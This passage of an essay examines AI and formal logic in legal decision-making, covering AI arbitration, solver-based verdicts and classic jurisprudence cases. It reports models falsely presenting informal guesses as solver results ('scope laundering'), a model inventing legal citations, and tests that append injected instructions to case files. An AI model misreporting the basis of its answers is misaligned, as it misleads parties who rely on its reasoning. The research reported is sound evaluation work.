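Most participants missed the omissions. Although 39.4 percent reported an error when a step was missing, fewer than that had found the gap, since 15.5 percent reported errors even in sound reasoning. People agreed with the verdict almost as much when a step was missing as when the reasoning was complete, and they reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that models produced without interference, and that models asked to find the errors missed omissions more often than other flaws.

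The participants made snap judgments about everyday morality, and a lawyer with a client and a deadline for appeal would read more closely. But her task would also be harder. The participants were looking for a missing step in an argument, which an attentive reader can notice. A letter that refuses Adler because of her grandson and leaves out the house is a complete argument, so even careful reading cannot show that something else produced the refusal.

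### An arbitrator's draft

The American Arbitration Association already has a language model write reasoned decisions in real disputes, with a person at the end of the process. The association is a non-profit that runs private proceedings in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. Its "AI arbitrator" has been available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. According to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

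The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the following procedure:

1. The parties file their arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each submission.
2. The system summarizes the claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties check the summaries.
3. It produces an overview of the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues, and the parties comment on it.
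4. It summarizes the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and she can give it feedback.
5. It drafts an award with brief reasoning.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, and signs the award.

The parties' review in steps 2 and 3 guards against classification errors. A builder who reads that he finished in June, when he finished in May, can have the mistake corrected before anyone relies on it, a chance Robodebt's victims did not have. But the parties never see the analyses in step 4 or the draft in step 5.

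The American Arbitration Association describes its AI arbitrator's role in different ways. Under its rules, the parties consent to have the AI arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalizes. On its web page, the association denies that the system makes case decisions on its own. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's". This makes the human arbitrator responsible for the award but leaves open whether the human's or the AI's reasoning produced the result.

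Suppose a roofer claims $60,000 for extra work, and the system's draft award rejects his claim because he gave notice after the contract's deadline. The arbitrator may skim the draft and sign it. The award then gives the system's reasons, which are only as faithful as the model's text is to how it reached its verdict. Or she may study the contract, reach the same view independently and sign the same draft. The award is identical in both cases, but in the second the reasons are also hers.

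She may instead decide that the notice point is wrong, because the other side had waived the deadline, but keep the rejection on the ground that the work was part of the original job. She wrote this new reason herself, but she looked for it after seeing the rejection in the system's draft. If that is why she found it, the award is a post-hoc rationalization of the system's verdict. An award that reverses the draft would be the clearest sign of independent judgment, although even then her picture of the dispute would come partly from the system's summaries.

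Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, fears that automation bias, which Citron blamed for the failure of human review in Colorado, will move arbitrators from original reasoning to "post-hoc validation". Arbitrators are better placed than Colorado's county workers, since they are experienced lawyers or builders who have one file to consider and can rewrite anything in the draft. The association could test how often they do so by giving several arbitrators the same closed file, some with a draft that reaches one result and some with a draft that reaches the opposite, and checking whether their awards follow the drafts.

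A losing party has little chance of finding out about a particular award. The roofer isn't allowed to see the draft, so he can't compare the award with it. He has also agreed under the rules not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify.

Courts have begun to hear complaints about arbitrators who used AI without such an agreement. In April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an award in which a language model had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. The court found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court added that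 an award may stand if the arbitrator used AI only minimally or for secondary purposes.

In an American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party argued that an arbitrator who outsources a decision to an AI is no better than one who outsources it to another person. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds, so the court never ruled on the argument.

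The arbitrator in Quebec revealed his reliance on AI by citing cases that didn't exist. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring mistakes. Genuine citations would not have shown that he had decided the case himself. Judging by the swapped articles, they would not even have shown that the model's verdict depended on the cases cited.

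## Can a language model write the logic and leave the verdict to a solver?

If a separate program computes a verdict from the law and the stated facts, the verdict must follow from them. Several research groups have therefore used language models to translate the statute and the case file into formal statements, a step called *autoformalization*, rather than to decide the case. A *solver*, a program that mechanically determines what follows from such statements, then produces the verdict. For Ruth Adler's claim, the model would write the statute as a rule and her age, income and living arrangements as facts, and the solver would derive an award or a refusal.

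The Prolog program for the British Nationality Act divided the work in a similar way, but a student translated the Act and a user supplied the facts. Here a language model does both. The solver's inference is faithful by construction, but the model has already read about Adler's large house when it writes whether she lives alone, so the house could influence what it writes.

### What a solver computes

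Z3, a widely used solver, checks whether a set of statements is *satisfiable*, meaning that all of them can be true at once. Suppose it receives the two heating allowance rules that clashed in the Catala example, along with three facts about the claimant:

1. Anyone aged 80 or over receives €450 and no other amount.
2. Anyone who heats with oil receives €400 and no other amount.
3. The claimant is 82.
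4. She heats with oil.
5. Her income is €11,000.

No allowance makes all five true, so Z3 reports that they are unsatisfiable. It can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the statements that conflict on their own. The smallest core here is statements 1 to 4, so her income has nothing to do with the conflict. If any one of those four is dropped, the rest can all be true.

The core identifies the conflict but does not resolve it, and a program instructed only to restore consistency could delete the oil heating.

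The same check can establish a verdict. A conclusion follows from a set of statements if

statements ∧ ¬conclusion

is unsatisfiable, because then the conclusion can't be false while the statements are true. The statements rule the conclusion out if adding it to them makes the set unsatisfiable. If both combinations are satisfiable, the question is open. Suppose Adler's file contained nothing about who else sleeps at her address. Z3 would report that neither an award nor a refusal follows, whereas a Prolog program using negation as failure would treat the silence as an answer.

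When a refusal does follow, the core can serve as the stated reason. An award to Adler conflicts with the rule combined with the fact that she does not live alone, so the core includes both but not her age. If her income were also too high, there would be two smallest cores, and a letter based on only one would omit the other ground for refusal.

### Two grams of methamphetamine

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system they built for Chinese criminal cases. They illustrate it with the case of Gong Qiang, a repeat offender who sold a man called Luo two grams of methamphetamine and six "magu" tablets for 1,000 yuan.

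Two language models read the same account of the case, one told to maximize the chance of conviction and the other the chance of acquittal. The prosecution model listed Gong's earlier drug convictions and cited the article on reoffending. The defence model pointed to the small quantity and cited the article on confession. Both cited Article 347, on drug trafficking. Another model then combined their output into facts the solver could use, including that Gong had reoffended within five years and had confessed truthfully.

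For Article 347, Z3 tried four rules in order of severity:

| Rule | Sentence | Satisfied by Gong's facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantity or severe circumstance | 15 years, life or death | No |
| 10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine | More than 7 years | No |
| Smaller quantity with a serious circumstance | 3 to 7 years | No |
| Smaller quantity without one | Up to 3 years | Yes |

A "judge" model received this result and sentenced Gong to two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had given him fourteen months and a fine of 11,000 yuan.

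The solver derived the range of up to three years, which follows from the rules and the facts, but nothing in the published example derives the two-year sentence. In their general description, Chen and colleagues have the solver look for the lowest penalty that the sentencing guidelines permit, but in a range of up to three years that would not be 24 months. The article on reoffending calls for a heavier sentence and the article on confession for a lighter one, yet the example assigns no number of months to either. Six months or three years would also have been within the range. The proof doesn't account for the ten-month difference between the model's sentence and the court's, which is the part of the judgment that matters most to Gong.

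Even the range depends on what the models left out. Z3 rejected the rule for three to seven years because the facts included none of the serious circumstances on the system's list, such as leading a gang or using armed protection. If the file had mentioned a gun and both models had missed it, Z3 would have returned the same range with the same proof.

When the statements conflict, L4M uses the unsatisfiable core to identify which ones the extracting models should revise or drop. It allows three rounds of revision before a person can step in. This procedure can catch a misreading, but a model might also drop a true fact, like the oil heating above, because it causes the conflict. The final proof would be valid, and its reader would not know that the fact had been dropped.

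Chen and colleagues compared predicted sentences with real ones. L4M was off by 17.3 months on average when it had to find the applicable articles itself, slightly worse than the 16.0 months of Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model working alone. When both received the correct articles, L4M's error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of any system tested, while Claude's stayed at about 16. About 94 percent of L4M's sentences passed the solver's check and were within the legal range. The same share of sentences from o4-mini, another model working alone, were also within the range but were off by 28.6 months, so a sentence can be legal and still be far from what a court would impose.

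### Changes that should not matter

A solver-based system should do well on the counterfactual test, because its verdict can change only when its facts or rules do. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with LexGuard, which also has opposed models extract the facts and Z3 check the law. They made some edits to cases that should change the applicable articles, such as adding that a suspect turned himself in, and others that should change nothing, such as a paraphrase, the defendant's wealth or a reference to a law that does not apply.

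LexGuard bans irrelevant attributes, such as the defendant's gender, from its formal rules. If two files differ only in the defendant's gender, and the models extract the same legal facts from both, Z3 must find the same articles applicable. But the models that extract the facts still read the whole file, so gender could affect which facts they extract.

The results fit this division. Chen and colleagues appended misleading text to case files, such as an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. LexGuard's choice of articles stayed the same in only 26 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.2, the language model inside LexGuard, working alone. The added text made 50 percent of LexGuard's previously correct predictions wrong, and 56 percent of GPT-5.2's. Text with no place in the rules can therefore still alter the verdict through the facts. But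 these were deliberate attacks, so the results don't measure how either system would respond to a defendant's gender or to Adler's house.

LexGuard was better than GPT-5.2 at noticing edits that altered the applicable law, scoring 84 out of 100 against 74. It also did better with groups of easily confused articles, such as those on theft and fraud. When at least one article in such a group applied, LexGuard picked exactly the right ones 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2. A solver helps here because theft and fraud have different elements, and Z3 rejects an article if one of its elements is missing from the facts. In sentencing, however, LexGuard has the same limitation as L4M, because its rules yield a range of months and the system then selects a number from that range.

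### The purpose nobody defined

A translator also has to decide how much to add, because legal texts leave much unsaid and a solver can use only what someone has written down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a claim about the contract, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral").

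In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose not stated in the agreement. Many readers would accept this without a second thought. In logic, the two look like this for any purpose *p*:

clause: used for *p* → disclosed for *p*

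claim: used for *p* → stated in the agreement as *p*

The claim does not follow, because a party might disclose information for a purpose that the agreement never mentions. It follows only if someone adds

assumption: disclosed for *p* → stated in the agreement as *p*

Suppose an inventor sends drawings to a manufacturer under such an agreement, which mentions only a possible licence. The manufacturer uses them to price a prototype, and she sues. If the translation includes the assumption, the solver infers that she did not disclose the drawings for pricing, because the agreement does not mention pricing, and concludes that the manufacturer broke the contract. Without the assumption, the solver can't find a breach until somebody establishes why she sent the drawings, and an email in which she asked for a price would clear the manufacturer. The verdict therefore depends on a sentence that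 is in neither the contract nor the evidence. The trace would at least list that sentence among the premises, where the manufacturer's lawyer could attack it if the lawyer noticed that the model had added it.

Such gaps are common. Wang and colleagues took several hundred examples from the ContractNLI collection and relabelled them by strict logic. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". They then added variants that supplied the missing information, for a total of 610 examples.

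A high score in this study means agreement with a strictly logical reading of the clauses, which may not always be the legally correct one. For example, one clause covers all information disclosed, regardless of the way or form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues label as neutral the claim that this may include information conveyed verbally, because the clause does not expressly say that speech is a form of disclosure. A court would probably readily accept that the clause covers speech.

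Wang and colleagues tested five models in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the clause and the claim and gave a label. In another, it translated both into logic and was told to run the solver on the translation and report the result. Wang and colleagues also ran Z3 themselves on the translations. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for each method and the percentage of cases in which the model's code was still unusable after three repair attempts.

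| Model | Model reads the text | Model reports a result from the logic | Z3 run on the logic | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Z3 did no better with three of the five models' translations than the 48 percent it would have scored by labelling everything neutral. The models' own verdicts from the same logic were more accurate in every case, which seems to favour leaving the solver out.

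Part of the gap arises because code that never ran was counted as wrong. Among GPT-OSS's usable programs, Z3 was right about 64 percent of the time, making it almost exactly as accurate as the model's own reports. The figures for Claude are also uncertain, because an accuracy of 74.5 percent implies errors in 25.5 percent of cases, but the error types that Wang and colleagues list for Claude's solver runs add up to only 12 percent.

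The rest of the gap is more troubling, because the models often reported a label as the solver's result when Z3, run on the same logic, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, or 28.6 percent for Qwen if unusable code is excluded. In these cases, the model had relied on an informal assumption that was missing from the logic and presented its answer as a formal result. The answer was often correct, but a manufacturer who read that a solver had found a breach would look for the error in the logic, which would contain no such finding.

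An office can prevent this fault by running the solver itself and taking the verdict only from the solver's output. The drawback is that a statement missing from the translation leaves the question open. In 18 percent of all cases, Z3 returned "neutral" on GPT-OSS's translation even though the clause entailed the claim. Some translations instead added content that wasn't in the clause. One clause required only that each party return all materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions and obligations surviving the end of the contract.

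### How often is the translation right?

Tax law allows a cleaner measurement because each case has one correct amount. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented cases, using versions of nine US tax code sections that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguities. The models either calculated the tax directly or wrote the statute and the case as a Prolog program. If the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

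| Model | Direct: right / wrong | Through Prolog: right / wrong / unanswered | Share of answers wrong, direct → Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 44% → 17% |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 24% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 26% → 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 52% → 44% |

Writing a program helped o3 a great deal, but for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it mostly turned right answers into unanswered cases, and the remaining answers were only slightly more reliable. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an amount only when two separately written programs agreed on it. With o3, the two programs agreed on the right amount in 65 cases and on a wrong amount in 9, and the other 26 cases went unanswered.

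Results were much better when people translated the statute first. The language model then had to write only the facts of each case in Prolog, with the five most similar cases and their correct translations as examples. The model classifies facts instead of interpreting the statute, and a taxpayer's lawyer has one translation of the statute to examine instead of a new one for every taxpayer.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder arrangement, in which the model translates the law afresh for each case. Its 6,232 tasks cover US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The reported results are for small subsets chosen to be especially difficult, which partly explains the low scores. On difficult tax calculations, the best result was 44.4 percent, from o3 writing Prolog without examples. On baggage fees, o3 was right 37.8 percent of the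 time answering directly, 18.5 percent writing Prolog without examples and 90.8 percent writing Prolog with examples. On yes-or-no questions about tax, most models did better without Prolog. Newer models have since surpassed all of these results, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores.

Dou and colleagues classified the mistakes in cases that three leading models got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, 97 percent of the failures with examples came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common mistake was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status, at 42 percent, followed by a wrong rule at 31 percent. In the baggage cases, all the failures were numerical. A system with a solver can still get its sums wrong because the solver performs whatever calculation the model has written. If the program charges for the wrong number of bags, the total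 will be wrong even though Prolog adds up the fees correctly.

Checking such programs only by their answers can miss these faults, because a program with the wrong rule can easily give the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Bench-Capon's networks did so when they ignored two conditions of his invented benefit. To build their collection, Dou and colleagues had a language model write a reference program for each task, and kept it if it ran and gave the known answer. People then reviewed a sample.

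Comparing a program with one written by experts has the opposite problem. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models translate provisions of French law into Catala, a language designed for legislation, and scored the results mainly by how closely they resembled code written by lawyers and programmers. GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2 percent of the test provisions with no examples and for 89 percent with sixteen. Lorenzo and colleagues also trained models for the task, the best of which reached 93 percent. They did not run the programs on test cases.

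How closely the model's code resembles the experts' code is a poor guide to whether it has the same legal effect. In one case, the model wrote that a rule applied up to and including 30 April, where the experts had written "before 1 May". It lost points for the difference, though the two mean the same. In another case, on housing benefits, the excerpts that Lorenzo and colleagues print differ only in the closing date, which is 31 December 2023 in the model's version and 1 October in the experts'. An office that used the model's code would apply the wrong amount for three months. In some of the examples, the provision didn't contain the date, so the model had made it up. In a third case, the model left out an exception that the text introduces with the French for "except in the case of". Lorenzo and colleagues see such code as a draft that could save lawyers and programmers time, and do not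 recommend using it as it stands.

### Who approves the logic?

If the translation is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to have experts approve it. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a trial of this with Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when an organization may lawfully process personal data. PROLEG is a version of Prolog for legal reasoning that separates general rules from exceptions, so it can reflect which side must prove what. ChatGPT-5 turned each provision into if-then rules and then into a program. Legal experts reviewed the rules, PROLEG specialists reviewed the program, and another team ran it on invented cases. In one, a bank wants to keep using a customer's data after he withdraws his consent. The program prints a diagram in which the withdrawal, as an exception, defeats the general rule that consent makes processing lawful.

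The experts found mistakes that would have been hard to spot by running the program. Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given". The model wrote that consent is not freely given if a company makes it a condition of a service that doesn't require the data. The experts objected that such a condition only counts against the consent, that how strongly it counts depends on the case, and that other considerations matter too. The model had turned a factor that courts weigh into a decisive rule. A program with this rule would reject some valid consents, and its stated reasons would be clear and faithful to how it decided, but legally wrong.

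Another correction shows that the experts are interpreting the law too. Article 6 permits processing to protect someone's "vital interests". The model narrowed this to interests essential for life or physical integrity, and the experts faulted it because private property might also count. But recital 46, in the GDPR's official introduction, refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, which supports something closer to the model's reading. A data protection authority might accept either reading. A rule the experts approve is therefore still an interpretation, although unlike the model's it has been examined, and a person who loses under it needs to know that the experts chose it.

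Experts are also slow, so *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) uses language models for the early checking. One model drafts a scenario, the facts and a formal rule. Four others score the draft from 0 to 100, one each for the scenario, the form of the rule, the logic and the law. The draft goes back for revision until the average is above 70, and then people review it. Averaging is risky because a draft with 95 for the scenario, the form and the logic and 0 for the law would average 71 and pass. The human reviewers are therefore the only real safeguard against a rule that is well written but legally wrong.

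Nguyen and colleagues found that the models did well with provisions that list explicit conditions. They had trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people break by doing nothing. They also confused procedures with rights. For example, a company may ask for proof of identity before it gives someone a copy of her data. If a model writes that proof as a condition of having the right, then under the model's rule a woman whose file lacks it has no right to her data. In law, she has the right and only needs to prove her identity.

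A *round-trip check* can catch some faults without experts. A model translates the logic into ordinary language and back into logic, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Wang and colleagues cite recent work by Amrollahi and colleagues that uses such a check to detect translations that depart from their source. It should be good at catching slips, such as a dropped "not", but it can't catch a misreading that both formal versions share. If the model translates "lives alone" as "no other adult ever stays overnight" and keeps that reading throughout, the two versions will match, and Adler will lose under a condition that parliament didn't enact. Wang and colleagues also point out that the check doesn't address which unstated assumptions are justified.

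They propose asking a lawyer about exactly those. When a question is open, the solver would search for the smallest set of extra statements that would settle it, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. In the inventor's case, the lawyer would see a single question, whether the parties could disclose information only for purposes stated in the agreement. In Adler's, an official would have to say whether a grandson who stays four nights a week during term shares her home. This is a far smaller task than checking a whole translation, and the answer would be recorded as a premise, along with the name of the person who gave it.

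The proposal works only if the right assumption is among the candidates. If a language model suggests them, it might offer the official a rule about the number of nights but not the possibility that a student living elsewhere is only a guest. Wang and colleagues have not tested the idea. Their two annotators disagreed on how to label 19 percent of the examples, mostly over whether a clause was enough by itself to support the claim, so the answers would probably vary.

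## What legal judgment is lost, and can it be put back?

An official uses legal judgment to decide whether Ruth Adler's grandson, a student, shares her home. He may consider how people ordinarily speak, ask why parliament wanted to help people who live alone, or notice something about her life that no form records. Legal philosophers and courts have argued about each of these abilities, mostly through a few well-known cases. A program can lack any of them and still give the true reasons for its decisions.

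### The truck in the park

In 1958, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. A judge can reason from the rule to a verdict in the core cases, but in the penumbra she must first decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle, and she can't settle that by logic.

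Hart's account would suit a programmer. The program could deal with cars and send roller skates to a person.

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied that judges have to consider a rule's purpose even when its words clearly apply. Suppose local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a judge can't tell whether the rule forbids the memorial without asking what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. They also arrest a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A program that checked only whether each man was asleep would convict the passenger and acquit the other man.

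If Hart is right, a designer can list the doubtful words and have a person decide the cases that involve them. That won't be enough if Fuller is right that a case can be doubtful even when every word in the rule is clear, because nothing will prompt the program to stop. Hart later conceded that a rule's obvious purpose can affect what its words mean, but he still held that most rules have a settled core.

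Language models do fairly well on Hart's question. Posner and Saran cite a study in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether things such as bicycles and skateboards are vehicles, and its answers matched people's reasonably well. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions an American appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. But matching ordinary usage does not answer Fuller's objection, because everyone already calls the truck a vehicle.

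### Six days in September

American tax law has a real case similar to Fuller's hypothetical truck. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend, so she arranged an indirect transfer.

- On 18 September, she had a new company, Averill, set up.
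- On 21 September, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her.
- On 24 September, Averill dissolved itself and gave her the Monitor shares.

Gregory sold the shares immediately for $133,333.33, deducted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. She relied on a section that exempted distributions of shares in a "reorganization". The definition included any transfer of assets from one corporation to another that left the first corporation or its shareholders in control of the second. United had transferred assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's shareholder, controlled Averill. A program that matched her deal against the definition, as TAXMAN did with takeovers, would have classified the deal as a reorganization and the distribution as exempt.

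Gregory lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The Court agreed that she had followed the terms of the definition and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it read "transfer" as one made to reorganize a business, and Averill had no business. The Second Circuit had already held in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) that facts can "answer the dictionary definitions of each term" without being what Congress meant.

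The counterfactual test shows that the outcome depended on whether Averill did any business. If Averill had taken over part of United's business and run it, Gregory could have won even though she wanted to save tax. With Averill doing nothing, she would have lost even if she had been indifferent to tax. The missing condition was a business purpose, which a programmer can add to the definition. Congress put a version of this requirement into the tax code in 2010.

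The repaired program would decide Gregory's case correctly. But someone would still have to judge what counts as a business purpose, and a tax adviser could try to satisfy that condition by giving a company like Averill a small business to run. The judges in 1935 noticed that the definition lacked a condition, which a program that only applies the definition can't do.

There is a serious objection to the Supreme Court's reliance on the statute's purpose. Tax law is a compromise between people who disagree about what the state should tax, and the compromise consists of the words they agreed on. A judge who looks behind those words for a purpose may find only her own. The official who refused Adler reasoned in much the same way when he decided that parliament never meant the allowance for someone with a large house. But he concealed his view of the purpose by citing the grandson, while the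 court published its view, so other lawyers could challenge it.

### The lookout

Sometimes neither the words of a rule nor its purpose includes the consideration that matters. In June 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. According to the prosecution's evidence, James Woodson had been drinking heavily, and Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson waited in the car with a rifle while Waxton shot the cashier dead. Leonard Tucker, who had gone into the store with Waxton, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and received 20 to 30 years. A jury convicted Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder, for which state law required the death penalty in every case.

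North Carolina had adopted this rule to remove arbitrariness. In 1972, the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down death sentences that juries imposed without guidance, and the state responded by taking the decision away from juries. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five of the nine justices rejected that solution too. Three of them objected that the law treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass" and wrote that a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime before it imposes death.

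The justices required courts to consider whatever might matter about a particular person. A legislature could add exceptions for lookouts or for men who had been threatened, but nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*, the ruling spared Woodson and 120 others on death row. Woodson left prison in 1993 and later became a preacher.

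The lead opinion in *Woodson v. North Carolina* also describes how juries behaved under earlier laws that made death the automatic sentence for murder. Because they couldn't change the sentence, juries often refused to convict people they believed were murderers. The opinion therefore said that the state had "simply papered over" the problem of jury discretion. The county workers in Colorado did the same thing as those juries when they typed false incomes into the benefits system. A rule that leaves no room for judgment can make decisions less faithful, because people who can't bear the result will misstate the facts to avoid it.

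### A table for disability claims

The justices stressed that death is a unique punishment. Seven years later, the Court approved the use of a table to decide who receives disability benefits. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, had applied for benefits in 1979. She qualified only if she could do neither her old job nor any other job in the national economy, given her age, education and experience.

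Until 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at each hearing about which jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that experts treated similar people differently. The government then published a table showing whether enough suitable jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. An administrative law judge, the official who hears such claims, found that Campbell could do "light work", was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs. Under Rule 202.10 of the table, there were jobs for such a person, so he refused her claim.

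In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Court upheld the use of the table. It separated what Campbell herself could do from what jobs existed in the country. The number of jobs was the same for every claimant, so the government could settle it once instead of arguing about it at a quarter of a million hearings a year. Evidence about Campbell stayed open in several ways. She could

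- prove how much she could lift, or how long she could stand;
- show that she had limitations the table didn't take into account;
- ask the judge not to apply the age bands "mechanically" if she was close to a boundary.

If the table did not describe her accurately, the judge was not allowed to apply it.

This is a good model for a program that decides claims, because it fixes the inference and leaves the classification open to evidence. Robodebt would have failed the Court's test because it replaced a fact about the individual, whether he earned money in a particular fortnight, with a general assumption.

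However, Campbell's own hearing shows that a chance to present evidence may help little in practice. Light work meant lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work", while another reported that she could lift only 10 pounds. If the judge had believed the second doctor, the table would have classified her as disabled. Justice Brennan pointed out that when Campbell said she couldn't lift things, the judge didn't ask how much. Justice Marshall added that she had no lawyer and that nobody had told her what light work meant. She later applied again, and the government found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that nobody had explored at the first hearing. The judge had given clear reasons for refusing her, and the table's result followed from them, but he hadn't asked the questions needed to support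 those reasons.

### In defence of rules that fit badly

The philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a bad fit with its reason is part of what makes something a rule. A rule makes a difference only when it requires a result that its reason would not. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy the customers. The ban keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog and lets in a screaming child. If the manager admits every dog that won't annoy anyone, he is applying the reason for the ban rather than the ban.

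Schauer thought this could be justified. Officials make mistakes about purposes, and some abuse the power to consider them. People also need to plan. If Adler knows that the income limit is €15,000, she can earn €14,900 without wondering whether an official will think it's too much for a woman with a large house. But Schauer allowed officials to set a rule aside when the reasons for doing so are exceptionally strong.

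That exception is hard to program because somebody has to notice that a case is exceptional. Schauer's argument is also stronger for an income limit, which was always going to be somewhat arbitrary, than for the three-night limit, which a ministry wrote without thinking of carers. And it supports choices that a legislature has made, but not a choice that a programmer made because brackets were missing.

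### Leith against Imperial College

Philip Leith, a law professor who had trained in computer science, denied that law had much of a settled core to program, and in 1986 he published an attack on the nationality program and its methods. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) looks back on the dispute and calls law "agonistic", meaning that a legal position takes shape only against an opposing one. The same words can support different readings when money is at stake. Leith asks his readers to imagine two people in court, each waving a printout that shows he should win. Courts also keep changing their readings, but a formalization stays as its programmer left it.

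He also draws on interviews in which barristers told him and his colleague John Morison that procedure and facts mattered more to their work than the text of the law. One barrister thought the success of almost every case depended on the judge.

Leith reports that Marek Sergot, one of the program's makers, replied in 2002 that Leith was wrong on nearly every point. Sergot and Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, had given a fuller answer in a 1990 article on logical models in law. They distinguished simple systems, which contain one fixed reading of a text and can help with routine administration, from more complex ones that would contain several conflicting readings. So the group did not have to claim that a statute has only one meaning. The two printouts would also be more useful than Leith suggests, since a judge could compare them to find the rule or fact on which they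 differ.

Leith's evidence from barristers is also biased, because barristers see the claims that people dispute, and most claims never reach them. The British system that forecast 300,000 pensions a year rarely had to deal with rules whose meaning was in doubt. That system also counts against his view that working legal expert systems amounted to little, although he may be right about the more ambitious ones. His best point is that when a program applies one reading of a rule 300,000 times without a dispute, the reading may be settled, or the people it harms may not know that there is another.

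Diver has a similar worry about automated rules. He places uses of code on a spectrum, and each step along it leaves people fewer chances to argue before the rule takes effect. At one end, code makes statutes easier to search. Next, it helps drafters test policies. Further along, companies build the official code version of a law into their own software, and then a government uses its version to deliver services. At the far end, a legislature enacts the code and machines enforce it.

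Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who led the research project Diver wrote for, has described this as freezing the future, because a programmer has to settle cases that nobody has seen yet.

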